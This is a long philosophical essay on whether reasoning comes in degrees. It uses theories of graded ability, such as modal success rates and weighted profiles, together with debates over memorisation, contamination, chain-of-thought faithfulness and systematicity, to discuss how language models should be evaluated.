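# Is reasoning a matter of degree? Human learners and the evaluation of language models

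## The dispute over whether language models reason

To reason is to draw conclusions from given information through connected steps. People disagree about whether reasoning is something a system either does or doesn't do, or something it can do to a greater or lesser extent, and more in some subjects than in others. The question became more important in practice with language models, computer programs that produce text and now solve many problems that people solve by reasoning. Some researchers think these programs reason, while others think they reproduce only the outward form of reasoning. Much of the disagreement is about what the word "reasoning" means.

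### How language models work and how researchers test them

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting the numbers inside the model until it predicts well which token (a word or part of a word) comes next. When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) use the example of a question about the first person on the Moon. The model outputs "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most likely continuation given its training data, without looking anything up in a record of the landing.

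A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that in 2022 researchers noticed language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when users showed them worked examples or just asked them to think step by step. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies trained models to write out these steps, called a chain of thought, without being asked.

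Researchers score and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A benchmark score is misleading if the problems or their answers were in the model's training data. This is called contamination, and it is hard to rule out for a model trained on much of the internet. In the post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), the pseudonymous researcher eggsyntax assumes that anything published before a model's training cut-off may be in its training data.

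Contamination matters because it makes it hard to tell whether a program has only memorised the cases it learned from or can generalise to different ones. One way to find out is to disguise a familiar problem. In a classic planning puzzle, the solver rearranges stacks of coloured blocks using permitted moves. The disguised version keeps the same rules but renames the moves and objects. The best language models before o1 solved 57.6% of the plain puzzles and at most 4.3% of the disguised ones, which suggests that they were relying on memory. An early release of o1 then solved 97.8% and 52.8%, according to eggsyntax's follow-up post, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024).

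The test is rough. In a footnote to the first post, eggsyntax pointed out that the disguise used English words unnaturally, with sentences in which one object could "feast" another, and that a version built from strings of random characters would be nearly incomprehensible to people too. Some of the drop in performance is therefore due to the puzzles being harder to read. As eggsyntax acknowledged, o1 also spent far more computation on each answer than its predecessors, though that hardly matters if the question is whether such a program can solve the disguised puzzles at all.

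### Rival definitions of reasoning

"General reasoning," as eggsyntax uses the term, means both thinking carefully and precisely, step by step, and applying that sort of thinking in novel situations. A pupil may have the first ability without the second, doing long division without error but getting lost when a problem calls for division without saying so. Writers on the subject also tend to have one ability or the other in mind. Those who speak of "planning" mostly mean the careful steps, while François Chollet, who designed a well-known benchmark of visual puzzles, uses "intelligence" mostly to mean handling novelty. Two critics who deny that language models reason may therefore be denying different abilities.

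The same post describes the models' generality as "very much a matter of degree". A later, more demanding version of the definition is harder to reconcile with this. It requires deduction, induction and abduction (inference to a likely explanation), carried out with almost no errors, in any subject, and used to build a self-consistent model of the matter in hand. A commenter objected that people make many errors and get by because they can tell, somewhat better than chance, when they are right. eggsyntax agreed that the criteria were at least partly "defining a scale rather than a threshold", especially those about errors and consistency. This concession is natural because "almost no errors" already implies a rate of error, and somebody has to choose the rate at which the word "reasoning" begins to apply.

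In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) rejects the word "reasoning" for language models on statistical grounds. He surveys definitions of reasoning and finds that most amount to thinking about something logically and systematically. He then describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that uses only the current stretch of text to assign a probability to each possible next token. On his account, training rewards only a match with the statistics of the data, so the output follows logic, when it does, because the data mostly did. Højer proposes calling what the programs do "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample.

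Højer also shows how one might measure the appearance of logic. Suppose someone rewrites a problem without changing its logic. A perfectly logical system would return the same probabilities for both versions, so the largest gap between a real model's two sets of probabilities, ε, measures how far it falls short. One could also test a rule such as modus ponens, which leads from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". A model follows the rule to within δ if it gives the conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ whenever the premises are in the text. Both ε and δ are amounts, so someone who believes that reasoning comes in degrees could use them to measure it. Højer thinks they would show only how stable the model's predictions are.

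The Markov description does not establish his conclusion on its own. Any digital computer has a finite number of states, and its next state depends only on its present state and input, so the same kind of description fits a computer running a program that checks proofs one valid step at a time. His conclusion depends on the claim that training a program to predict text never requires it to follow logic, and leaves it with regularities that hold in most cases but fail in some. Experiments can provide evidence about how far those regularities extend.

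Others attribute the appearance of reasoning to the user's interpretation. Floridi and colleagues describe language models as having a stochastic core and an abductive appearance, meaning that the program samples likely words but seems to the reader to be weighing explanations. Asked why a car might not start on a cold morning, a model mentions a weak battery and thick engine oil, then settles on the battery. A mechanic would say much the same, but on this view the model is following the pattern of many written explanations, which usually end on the most likely cause. They argue that the resemblance is systematic because people's reasoning shaped the training text, and that the design of chat programs strengthens it, so they don't call it a mere illusion. They compare a model to a student who has seen many worked examples and can solve a new problem in the same format, but may fail once the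 format changes.

If the appearance of reasoning lies with the user, one may conclude that it is worthless, or that people have never had anything else to judge by. Rapaport (2026) leans toward the second conclusion in discussing the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. On this view, what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. This suits a theory of how people use the word "intelligence", but it is less helpful for predicting whether a model will handle a new problem, which depends on the program and not on the impression it makes.

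A model's chain of thought does not settle whether it reasons, because the written steps may have little to do with the answer. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. In another experiment, from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, replacing correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. These results count against reading the chain of thought as a transcript of the model's reasoning. They leave open whether the model reasons through other internal computation, and in the first study the remaining 40% to 70% of steps had more than a minimal effect. Kambhampati, a leading sceptic, hypothesises that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he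 places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

### Two pictures of the models, and a question about people

Much of the dispute is between two opposed views. The sceptical view is often called the stochastic parrot view, after a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. It holds that a language model has a model of text but only a badly confused model of the world. On this view, the system passes examinations because its training data contained the same or similar questions along with the answers, and the credit belongs to the people who wrote those answers. It fails when someone slightly alters a familiar task because it has no coherent understanding.

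On the opposing view, the training text is rich enough for a language model to extract a largely coherent, if imperfect, picture of the world. Models pass examinations much as most people do, by combining pattern matching with things they have already worked out. Their failures on altered tasks are slips, in which they give the typical answer to the typical question, as a person does when only half paying attention. Telling them to go step by step helps because it gets them to do what a careful person does.

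A program that does well on familiar problems and badly on altered ones might lack the ability to reason, or it might have the ability but make slips, so this pattern, which critics often cite, does little to settle the dispute. Giving the program more room to work should make slips rare but should not supply a missing ability. On this point, the disguised block puzzles favour the explanation that models make slips, though o1 still failed on nearly half of them and differed from earlier models in its training as well as in the length of its working.

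If most people reason in the demanding sense only occasionally, and some perhaps never, then a model's failure to do so does not set it apart from them. In the Wason selection task, subjects see four cards and must say which to turn over to test a simple "if … then" rule, and most choose wrongly. A commenter on eggsyntax's follow-up cites the task as a sign of how poorly people can reason, but adds that subjects in such experiments were usually students earning course credit or online workers earning a few dollars, with little reason to stop and think. Even with effort, people need tools for some problems that are simple to state, such as playing tic-tac-toe in seven dimensions. Another reader observed that nobody plans a round of meetings without a calendar.

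People's errors do not show that they cannot reason. But a definition of reasoning strict enough to exclude language models for their errors will also exclude most people most of the time, unless it is based on what a reasoner can do at its best. Anyone who applies that standard to people has to judge models under their best conditions too.

### Levels of ability, or three values

In the discussion under eggsyntax's first post, eggsyntax and a debater much more sceptical about language models discussed whether intelligence is a matter of degree. Intelligence is a wider notion than reasoning, but they were arguing about tests of reasoning, and their positions can be applied to reasoning too. eggsyntax did not think of intelligence as a yes-or-no property, and spoke of an entity having some level of it, as with IQ. The sceptic agreed that intelligence has many values, but replied that below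 some level there is no meaningful intelligence at all, and that the range can be simplified to three classes: not intelligent, sort of intelligent and genuinely intelligent. The sceptic put rocks, abacuses and ordinary computers in the lowest class, and in 2024 put language models there too. In the sceptic's view, a system would need either very deep understanding of something reasonably broad or notably general ability to count as intelligent.

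This critic does not treat reasoning as all or nothing, as critics of language models are accused of doing. The three classes divide a scale at two points, and both debaters accept the scale. They disagree about where the divisions fall, and about whether what lies below the lower one is a small amount of reasoning or none. The critic's position on this last question is unstable, because the same comment allows that language models understand some things "to a shallow degree", such as a request in Korean to answer a question in English. That is hard to reconcile with putting them in the same class as rocks.

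Applied to reasoning, the exchange raises three questions. Is there a minimum below which a system does not reason at all? Where on the scale does the word "reasons" begin to apply, and is that point set by a fact about the world or only by convention? Does one scale cover every subject, or can a system reason well in algebra and poorly in planning?

### What models can do in December 2026

Language models now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in one attempt. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean, a language in which a computer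 can check every step of a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, which he found by working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 of its modules compiled without error. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was the standard statement of the hypothesis and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

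Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude cannot have copied a proof from its training data. This rules out the simplest form of memorisation. It also makes it very hard to defend placing language models at the bottom of the scale with the abacus, although a person guided the work and the result does not show how much of it Claude could have done alone. The remaining dispute is over how far the ability extends, how even it is across tasks and what kind of process produces it.

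There is reason to doubt that models reason equally well across subjects. Kambhampati points out that machines can check answers in mathematics and programming, which gives developers a clean training signal that most subjects lack. In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, an overview of the inquiry, eggsyntax reports that models could do scientific research in small invented domains, though unreliably, and sees no fundamental limit in their design. Checking a proof establishes whether it is correct, but not what kind of process produced it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that one wants "the right answer for the right reason", because that is what lets people trust a system, including in fields where no checker exists. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to ask what the models can do. Tal Linzen of New York University wants a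 system that applies a procedure reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Researchers can measure such reliability subject by subject.

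## What it means for an ability to come in degrees

An ability comes in degrees if one can have more or less of it, rather than just having it or lacking it. Most abilities appear to be like this. A forecaster who is right nine times out of ten is better at predicting the weather than one who is right only half the time, though both can predict it. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, finds it very hard to think of exceptions. Even the ability to raise a finger may come in degrees, since a patient recovering from a stroke gets better at it gradually.

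It is harder to say what a person with more of an ability has more of. A pianist keeps her ability to play while she is asleep, so the ability must involve what she would do, not only what she does. On the traditional account, a person who can do something is one who would do it if she tried. But that is either true or false of a person, so the account does not allow for one person to be better at something than another. Philosophers found a way round this problem while working on dispositions, which are tendencies such as the fragility of a glass.

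### Degree as a share of possible situations

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals*, argued that no single "would" statement captures a disposition. They imagined a sturdy concrete block that survives almost any fall but breaks if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. That one weakness does not make the block fragile, just as surviving one odd kind of drop would not make a crystal glass sturdy. They therefore proposed that a thing is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible ways of dropping it, and that one thing is more fragile than another if it would break in more of them.

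Jaster applies the same idea to people. On her account, someone has an ability if she succeeds in a large enough share of the relevant situations, actual or merely possible, in which she intends to do the thing. Jaster calls this share the modal success rate ("modal" because it covers what could happen as well as what does), and the higher it is, the greater the ability. It differs from a track record, which covers only actual attempts. An archer who has shot twice in her life and hit the target both times has a perfect track record but may still be mediocre. A benchmark score is also a track record. It is evidence of the modal success rate, and the evidence is better when the test problems are more representative of the rest.

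The relevant situations depend on what one wants to know. Jaster describes two equally good pianists, one of whom has shaky hands this morning from drinking too much coffee. Across ordinary days, they are equally able to play a difficult piece. If one counts only situations in which her hands are shaky, the second pianist is less able, though she can still play it. Both descriptions are correct, and neither is her "real" ability. The same applies to a language model that does well when it can write out its steps and badly when it has to answer at once.

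The proportion should also be of single situations, not types of situation, as Vetter argues in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* Vetter considers an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however it is dropped. Suppose we sort the possible drops into types, and count a type only if the object would break in every drop of that type. Any type may include a drop that the object happens to survive, so there may be no type that counts, and the object would then not be fragile at all. The same problem arises for language models, which may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. A model that gets every question right 99% of the time is very able, but if we counted only the questions it would get right on every attempt, there might be none to count.

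The proportion of successes is also hard to define mathematically. A situation can vary continuously, for example in the length of the agent's hair, so there are infinitely many relevant situations and infinitely many successes among them, and dividing one infinity by the other gives no definite answer. Jaster suggests using a measure of size similar to area, which lets us compare two shapes even though each contains infinitely many points. Failing that, she would use probabilities. Probabilities are enough for tests of problem-solving.

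### The formula and its weights

Suppose the relevant situations are problems of several types, numbered 1 to n. Let *p* be the solver's chance of success on a problem of a given type, and let *w* be that type's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then

degree of ability = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

If each weight is the share of problems of that type, the sum is the overall chance of success. Choosing the weights therefore means choosing which situations are relevant, and in what proportions.

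Suppose solver A has a 0.9 chance of solving an algebra problem and a 0.3 chance of solving a geometry problem, while solver B's chances are 0.6 and 0.7. If the two subjects count equally, A's degree is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 and B's is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, so B is ahead. If algebra has a weight of 0.8 and geometry 0.2, A's degree is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78 and B's is 0.48 + 0.14 = 0.62, so A is ahead. A is ahead whenever algebra's weight is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

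Which of the two solvers is better depends on how much each subject counts. More testing would not settle this, because we already know their chances exactly. An employer whose staff meet four algebra problems for every geometry problem has good reason to give algebra a weight of 0.8 and geometry 0.2. But there is no agreed collection of problems that makes up reasoning as such, so there may be no answer to which solver "reasons better" until somebody chooses the weights.

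Some comparisons do not depend on the choice of weights. If A had beaten B in both subjects, A would lead on any weights. We can also say that A is better than B at algebra without deciding how much geometry counts, though algebra has its own types of problem, so the same difficulty can arise there.

Jaster uses weights for another purpose, to combine how often someone succeeds with how well she performs, since people usually care about both. In what she calls a toy model, the overall success rate is SR = (*m* × *R*) + (*n* × *A*), where *R* is reliability, *A* is the quality of the performances, and *m* and *n* are how much each matters. Usually only reliability counts for an archer, while for a pianist it is usually quality that counts. Quality can be summed up by the average performance, the best or the worst. An emergency doctor may be judged by her worst days, while a mathematician trying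 to settle an open problem needs only one correct proof.

### Five respects in which reasoning can vary

Two solvers can have the same success rate and still differ greatly, even within one subject. It is easy to confuse reliability, which is how often a solver succeeds on problems of the same kind and difficulty, with the complexity it can reach, which is how many steps a problem can have before success drops away. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems at each length from one step to ten. Solver C gets every problem of up to five steps and no longer ones, while solver D gets half the problems at every length. Both score 0.5, but C is better on problems of up to five steps, and only D can solve any of the longer ones. If answers can be checked, D can also try again. Five independent attempts, each with an even chance of success, give D about a 97% chance of at least one right answer,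 while C gains nothing from repetition.

A solver whose success drops off at some length may still have the method. *Gradable know-how* (Zhang, 2022) discusses a mathematician who knows a procedure for finding any digit of π but will not live long enough to reach the digit in place 10⁴⁶. According to Zhang, he knows how to calculate that digit but not how to calculate it within a human lifetime, just as he does not know how to find the digit in place 100,000 within twelve seconds. Any test with a limit on time or length therefore measures a solver's method and stamina together.

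Breadth is the number of types of problem a solver can handle at a given standard. If the standard is a success rate of 0.5, solver B from the earlier example is broader than solver A, since B meets it in both subjects and A only in algebra. If the standard is 0.8, A is broader, since A still meets it in algebra and B meets it in neither subject. So one can't compare breadth without first setting a standard.

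A solver is robust to rewording if its success changes little when someone restates a problem with different words, names or numbers but the same logic. A solver that fails only on one bizarre phrasing is like Manley and Wasserman's crystal glass, which survives one odd fall but is still fragile, and the failure should hardly lower our opinion of the solver. A solver that succeeds only on the familiar phrasing is like their concrete block, which breaks in only one kind of fall. An average over many wordings separates these cases well. A worst-case measure, such as Højer's largest gap between a model's probabilities for two versions of a problem, fails to separate them because one bad wording is enough to make the gap large.

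Solvers also differ in how much help they need, such as a hint, a worked example or an instruction to go step by step. A pupil who solves a problem after one hint is less able than one who needs none, and more able than one whom no hint would help. The pupil who needs one hint and the pupil whom no hint would help get the same mark on an unaided test. To tell them apart, the examiner has to treat the help as part of the situation and measure the success rate with and without it.

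Combining all five into a single number requires choosing more weights. An ability profile, a set of separate scores, avoids that choice and lets readers apply the weights that suit their purpose.

### Graded ability and all-or-nothing knowledge

People say that someone partly knows how to mend a sink, or knows how to swim better than a friend does, but not that someone partly knows that Sussex is a county. Some philosophers conclude that knowing how to do something must be a different kind of state from knowing a fact, because only the first comes in degrees. Pavese (2017) rejects this inference in *Know-How and Gradability*. A graded phrase can describe a collection of yes-or-no facts. For example, if most of Karen's students have found a job, one can say that they have "for the most part" found a job, though no student has partly found one.

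Pavese gives one explanation for "partly" and another for "better". Suppose John has learned to knead the pasta for tagliatelle al ragù but not to make the sauce. He knows partly how to make the dish because he knows part of a complete answer to the question of how to make it, and he either knows each piece of that answer or doesn't. "Better" depends on the quality of the answer. The baseball pitcher Mariano Rivera knew only one way to close out a game, with a pitch called the cut fastball, but he knew how to do it better than anyone else because his answer was better than theirs.

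A pupil's ability in geometry might consist of rules that she either has or lacks. It would still come in degrees, since a pupil with eight of ten rules can generally solve more problems than one with four. Pavese does not deny that abilities have degrees. She suggests that knowing how to do something brings success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant circumstances, and notes that this proportion can be low. Even the best baseball player, she says, hits a home run only 9% of the time. But her argument does count against assuming that better reasoners must have more of some single inner quantity.

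Zhang thinks Pavese's explanation is incomplete. He imagines four species that know the same method of hitting a baseball. The first has no arms and never hits one. The best batters of the other three succeed 12%, 40% (humans) and more than 87% of the time. In his view, the stronger species know better how to hit a baseball, though their knowledge of the method is the same. The example may not persuade Pavese, who treats bodily strength as separate from know-how. In reasoning, differences in reliability are more likely to come from attention and memory, and it is less obvious whether these are part of knowing the method or of being able to carry it out.

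The way people learn provides an independent argument that abilities come in degrees. We learn to cook by cooking, which seems to require that we already know how to cook. In *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How*, Piñeros Glasscock argues that the best solution to this old puzzle is that know-how comes in degrees. If so, a pupil can learn to write proofs by writing poor ones, because a little of the ability is enough to start.

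### Yes-or-no words on a graded scale

People often use yes-or-no words for things that come in degrees, as when they say that someone is or isn't tall. Jaster explains that the context sets a threshold on the scale, and the word applies above it. A boy may be tall among the children at his kindergarten but not when he is trying to reach a window sill. In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter treats "fragile" in the same way. Champagne glasses, tumblers, bricks and steel bridges are progressively harder to break, and which of them count as fragile depends on the conversation.

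Words for abilities work like this too. Jaster gives the example of a poor driver who has driven once or twice. She may truthfully say she can drive if someone needs a car moved across an empty car park, and that she can't if the car has to cross a crowded city. Two people could disagree about whether she "can drive" while agreeing about everything she would do at the wheel. Part of the dispute over whether language models reason may be of this kind.

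Thresholds on a smooth scale lead to a puzzle. A man who is two metres tall is tall. It also seems that a man one millimetre shorter than a tall man must be tall. But if we apply that rule 500 times, we must conclude that a man of one and a half metres is tall. This is called the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version is about removing grains of sand from a heap one by one. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the rule. Some hold that there is an exact boundary which nobody can know, and others that our use of the word "tall" leaves the boundary unsettled.

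The same puzzle arises for reasoning if we start with a solver who succeeds on 95% of problems and lower the rate a tenth of a percentage point at a time. The cases at each end stay clear, so there is still a difference between solvers who reason and solvers who don't. But the clear cases don't show that there must be a sharp line between them, and a yes-or-no word can be useful and mostly uncontroversial without one. If solvers fell into two groups with a wide gap between their success rates, the gap might be a natural place to draw the line, but only experiments could show whether they do.

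The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished "flat" from "variable" rationality. Flat rationality is the basic competence that makes a being rational at all, and every rational being has it equally. Variable rationality comes in degrees and divides into separate competences, so a person may be strong in one and weak in another. In *Reason and Reasoning*, a chapter of his book *Aspects of Reason*, Grice (2001) discusses plain misreasoning, incomplete reasoning, as when someone leaves out steps, and cases he calls "too good to be reasoning". He argues that the last two suggest the distinction. An expert who sees the answer at once, with no working to show, might be an example of too-good reasoning. She takes fewer steps than a beginner, but it would be strange to call her less rational for it.

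With this distinction, one can say that a young child and a professor both reason, in the flat sense, and that the professor reasons far better. "Does it reason?" can also mean two different things. The flat notion might be a threshold on the variable one, as "tall" is a threshold on height, and its boundary would then probably be vague. Or it might refer to a certain kind of process, and then a high success rate would not be enough to show that a system uses that process.

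### Results and how a solver reaches them

A success rate measures how often a solver gets the right answer, but a solver can do that without taking any of the connected steps that make up reasoning. On a test with four options per question, someone who guesses will get about a quarter of the questions right, and someone who has memorised the answer key will get them all right.

Lucky successes are a problem for any theory of ability. Mandelkern describes a conflict between two natural thoughts, that being able to do something requires control over it and that doing it shows that one is able to. A beginner who hits the bullseye by a fluke seems to have the ability according to the second thought but not the first. This conflict is much weaker if ability comes in degrees. The beginner's throw shows that her chance of hitting the bullseye is above zero, but that chance could still be tiny.

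Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, defines the degree of an ability in terms of luck. Rates like Jaster's leave out some failures because they include only the situations in which the agent intends to act, and counting only those in which she tries has the same problem. Emma always manages to take a sweet when she tries to, but a lapse in her mental processing occasionally keeps her from trying. Her success rate would be perfect on either count, though her ability is not. Storrs-Fox therefore considers what could easily have happened instead of a given success, through a similar chain of causes. He sets aside the cases in which the agent deliberately holds back, and the "fragility" of the success is the share of the remaining cases in which she doesn't do the thing. An ability's liability to fail equals the fragility of its least fragile exercise.

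Storrs-Fox writes about what someone can do on a particular occasion and takes no position on general abilities, but the criticism applies to tests as well. If a pupil's mind wanders and she never starts on a question, a success rate based only on the questions she attempted will overstate her ability. If she skips it because she is bored, the blank is little evidence of her ability either way. An examiner can ask her which it was. It is less clear how to find out with a computer program.

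Memorised answers are harder to deal with than luck, because they succeed every time. The usual remedy is to widen the set of relevant situations. Someone who has learned the answer key gets every question on the test right but has a low success rate once the set includes altered questions, which is why researchers disguise familiar puzzles. Widening the set exposes any method that fails somewhere in it, but would not expose a program that had a stored answer to every question in the set, however wide. That program would be as good as any other for a user who only wants answers, but its success rate would not measure whether it reasons.

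One can respond to this objection by changing what counts as a success. Giving the right answer and working it out through valid steps are separate tasks, and a solver has a success rate for each. If a pupil answers 90 of 100 problems correctly, 60 of them by valid steps, her rate is 0.9 for answering and 0.6 for reasoning to the answer. Both rates come in degrees, so the objection counts against scoring answers alone but does not show that reasoning has no degrees. Measuring the degree of reasoning is much harder than scoring answers, because the examiner has to find out which steps the solver really took, and a language model's written chain of thought is an unreliable record of them.

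## Arguments that reasoning is all or nothing

The claim that reasoning is all or nothing can mean only that a system below some minimum does not reason at all, which allows any number of degrees above that minimum. It can also mean, more strongly, that reasoning does not vary above the minimum either, so no reasoner can reason better or further than another. Only the stronger claim would make it a mistake to measure reasoning on a scale.

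Four main arguments support one claim or the other. One grew out of tests of language models on large puzzles. The other three come from philosophers of mind, who were thinking mostly of people, animals and the small neural networks of the 1980s.

### The argument from general rules

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver has to move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A short rule solves it for any number of discs. The solver moves everything except the largest disc to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its destination, then moves the rest on top of it, using the same rule for each smaller stack. With *n* discs this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs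 and 1,023 for ten. According to The Decoder, even leading models struggled to carry out such simple procedures correctly and completely, and the researchers concluded that the models match patterns and lack reasoning that generalises.

The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

1. To reason is to apply a general rule.
2. Whoever has a general rule can apply it to problems of any size.
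3. Language models fail when the problems are large enough.

It follows that the models have no general rule and do not reason.

Size matters because, as Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) point out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, if we treat an ability as unlimited, we can't explain it by "inappropriate tricks" such as storing the answer to every question. A solver who has memorised the moves for up to seven discs will fail at eight, while one who has the rule has no reason to fail at eight or any larger number.

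But nobody can apply a rule to problems of every size, just as Zhang's mathematician cannot reach every digit of π. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that a speaker's knowledge of her language, like knowledge of how to add, is unlimited in itself, and that the limits come from memory and attention. Their evidence is that people understand difficult sentences better when they have more time, more motivation or a pencil and paper, none of which teaches them any grammar. Philosophers and linguists call what a system can do in principle its competence, and what it does under the conditions of a given test its performance. The claim that whoever has a rule can apply it to problems of any size is true only of competence, but the models' failures are in performance. So the argument works only if the critic can show that the models did not simply run out of room or time, or stop early.

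The critic may reply that this makes it too easy to credit a system with a rule, because one can blame any failure on a lack of resources. But one can test that explanation by giving the system more of the resource. A person who loses track of a long sum in her head gets it right on paper, but paper doesn't help someone who has only memorised some answers. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, reran part of the Tower of Hanoi test and came to think that limited resources explained much of the failure.

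It is also unclear what should count as failing. The Decoder reports Chan's point that a model may be unable to write out the more than 32,000 moves for fifteen discs and still write a short program that solves the puzzle immediately. Writing the program comes closer to stating the rule than listing the moves does. A critic can object that the program appears in many textbooks, so the model may be repeating it. This is a good objection to using so famous a puzzle, but testers could address it by asking for a program that solves an unpublished puzzle, rather than going back to counting moves.

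The claim that reasoning is applying general rules fits long division better than it fits most reasoning. A mechanic who infers a weak battery from a slow start has no rule that covers every car. A defender can restrict the argument to deduction, where each valid step does follow a rule, but then its conclusion applies only to deduction.

Even in deduction, a solver can have something between a list of answers and a fully general rule. A pupil may subtract correctly except when a problem requires her to borrow from a zero. She has not memorised the answers, because her method works on many sums she has never seen, but the method is incomplete. Fodor and Pylyshyn, among the best-known defenders of rules in psychology, deny that rules have to produce "all or none" behaviour. Several rules may be active at once and affect the outcome together, and a rule might apply more or less strongly depending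 on how nearly its conditions hold.

The argument establishes only a minimum threshold for reasoning. A system that has just stored the answers to a puzzle does not reason about it, but it doesn't follow that every system that fails on the largest puzzles has just stored answers.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument against connectionism is about which thoughts a mind can have together. Connectionism is the view that the mind is a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Language models are networks of this general kind, but much larger than the ones connectionists used then.

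Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that any speaker who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They call the speaker's ability systematic, and claim that thought and inference are systematic too. Someone who can infer from "John and Mary went to the store" that John went to the store can do the same when the sentence lists three or four people. They deny that there are "punctate" minds, able to think seventy-four unrelated thoughts and no others.

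They then argue that thoughts must have parts, as sentences do, and that the mind must respond to how the parts are arranged. If the thought that John loves the girl has the same parts as the thought that the girl loves John, it is no surprise that a mind that can have one can also have the other. In a connectionist network, they say, representations are like items on a list and share no parts. One could build a network that drew all the inferences a person draws, but one could just as easily build a network that handled sentences with one, three or five clauses and failed on those with two, four or six. Connectionism therefore does not explain why no mind is like that.

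The conclusion that reasoning is all or nothing follows only if we also assume that a system's thoughts either have this structure or lack it, and that only a system whose thoughts have it can reason. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not argue for these assumptions, and some of what they write counts against them. They expect a mind that can make one inference to be able to make similar ones "pretty generally", but not always. In a footnote they allow that a mind might manage an inference with short premises and fail at one of the same form with longer premises. They are also unsure exactly how systematic natural languages are. Idioms are an exception, because knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket", so a small part of English is like a phrase book.

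Human reasoning seems to have gaps of the kind that Fodor and Pylyshyn say minds don't have. People often solve a logic problem about a familiar social rule but fail at one of the same form about letters and numbers. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that these people have the competence, but something about the unfamiliar problem interferes with their performance. That may be right, but then the same reply could be made for a language model that fails on an unfamiliar wording.

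Others have attacked the step from systematicity to structured thoughts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism* (in *Minds and Machines*) rejects it as an invalid inference to the best explanation, and finds that the argument that connectionism is incompatible with such structure begs the question. An inference to the best explanation is only as good as the rival explanations it considers, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that there seemed to be no others "on offer". Rivals soon appeared, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks that their designers or others had presented as meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but judges that it was generally unclear whether they did.

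Defenders of the argument reply with a dilemma, set out in *Systematicity redux*. A network that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by building structured thoughts out of its units is not an alternative to the theory that thoughts have structure. This is a serious problem for connectionism as a theory, but not for the claim that a network can reason. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that a network could implement a system of structured thoughts, and such a network would pass their test. The question is then whether training has produced such a structure in a given language model, and how consistently the model uses it.

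A researcher can investigate this by training a network on sentences in which John always does the loving, then testing it on sentences in which somebody loves John. She can repeat the experiment with other names, other verbs and more complicated sentences, and record how often the network succeeds. Its success rate may fall anywhere between that of the tourist and that of the fluent speaker. Fodor and Pylyshyn give a good reason to deny that a system reasons if it can draw only a few scattered inferences, but systems above that threshold can still differ in how many of the related inferences they can draw.

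### Davidson on thoughts and networks

Donald Davidson also held that thoughts come in groups, but for a different reason. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he takes a rational creature to be one that has beliefs, desires and other attitudes, and argues that it cannot have just one of these. His example is a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak tree. To believe that the cat is in the oak, the dog would need many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, have leaves and can burn. It would not need any particular one of these, but without a good number of them, nothing would make its state a belief about a tree rather than something else. On this account, a mind cannot start with a single thought and add others later.

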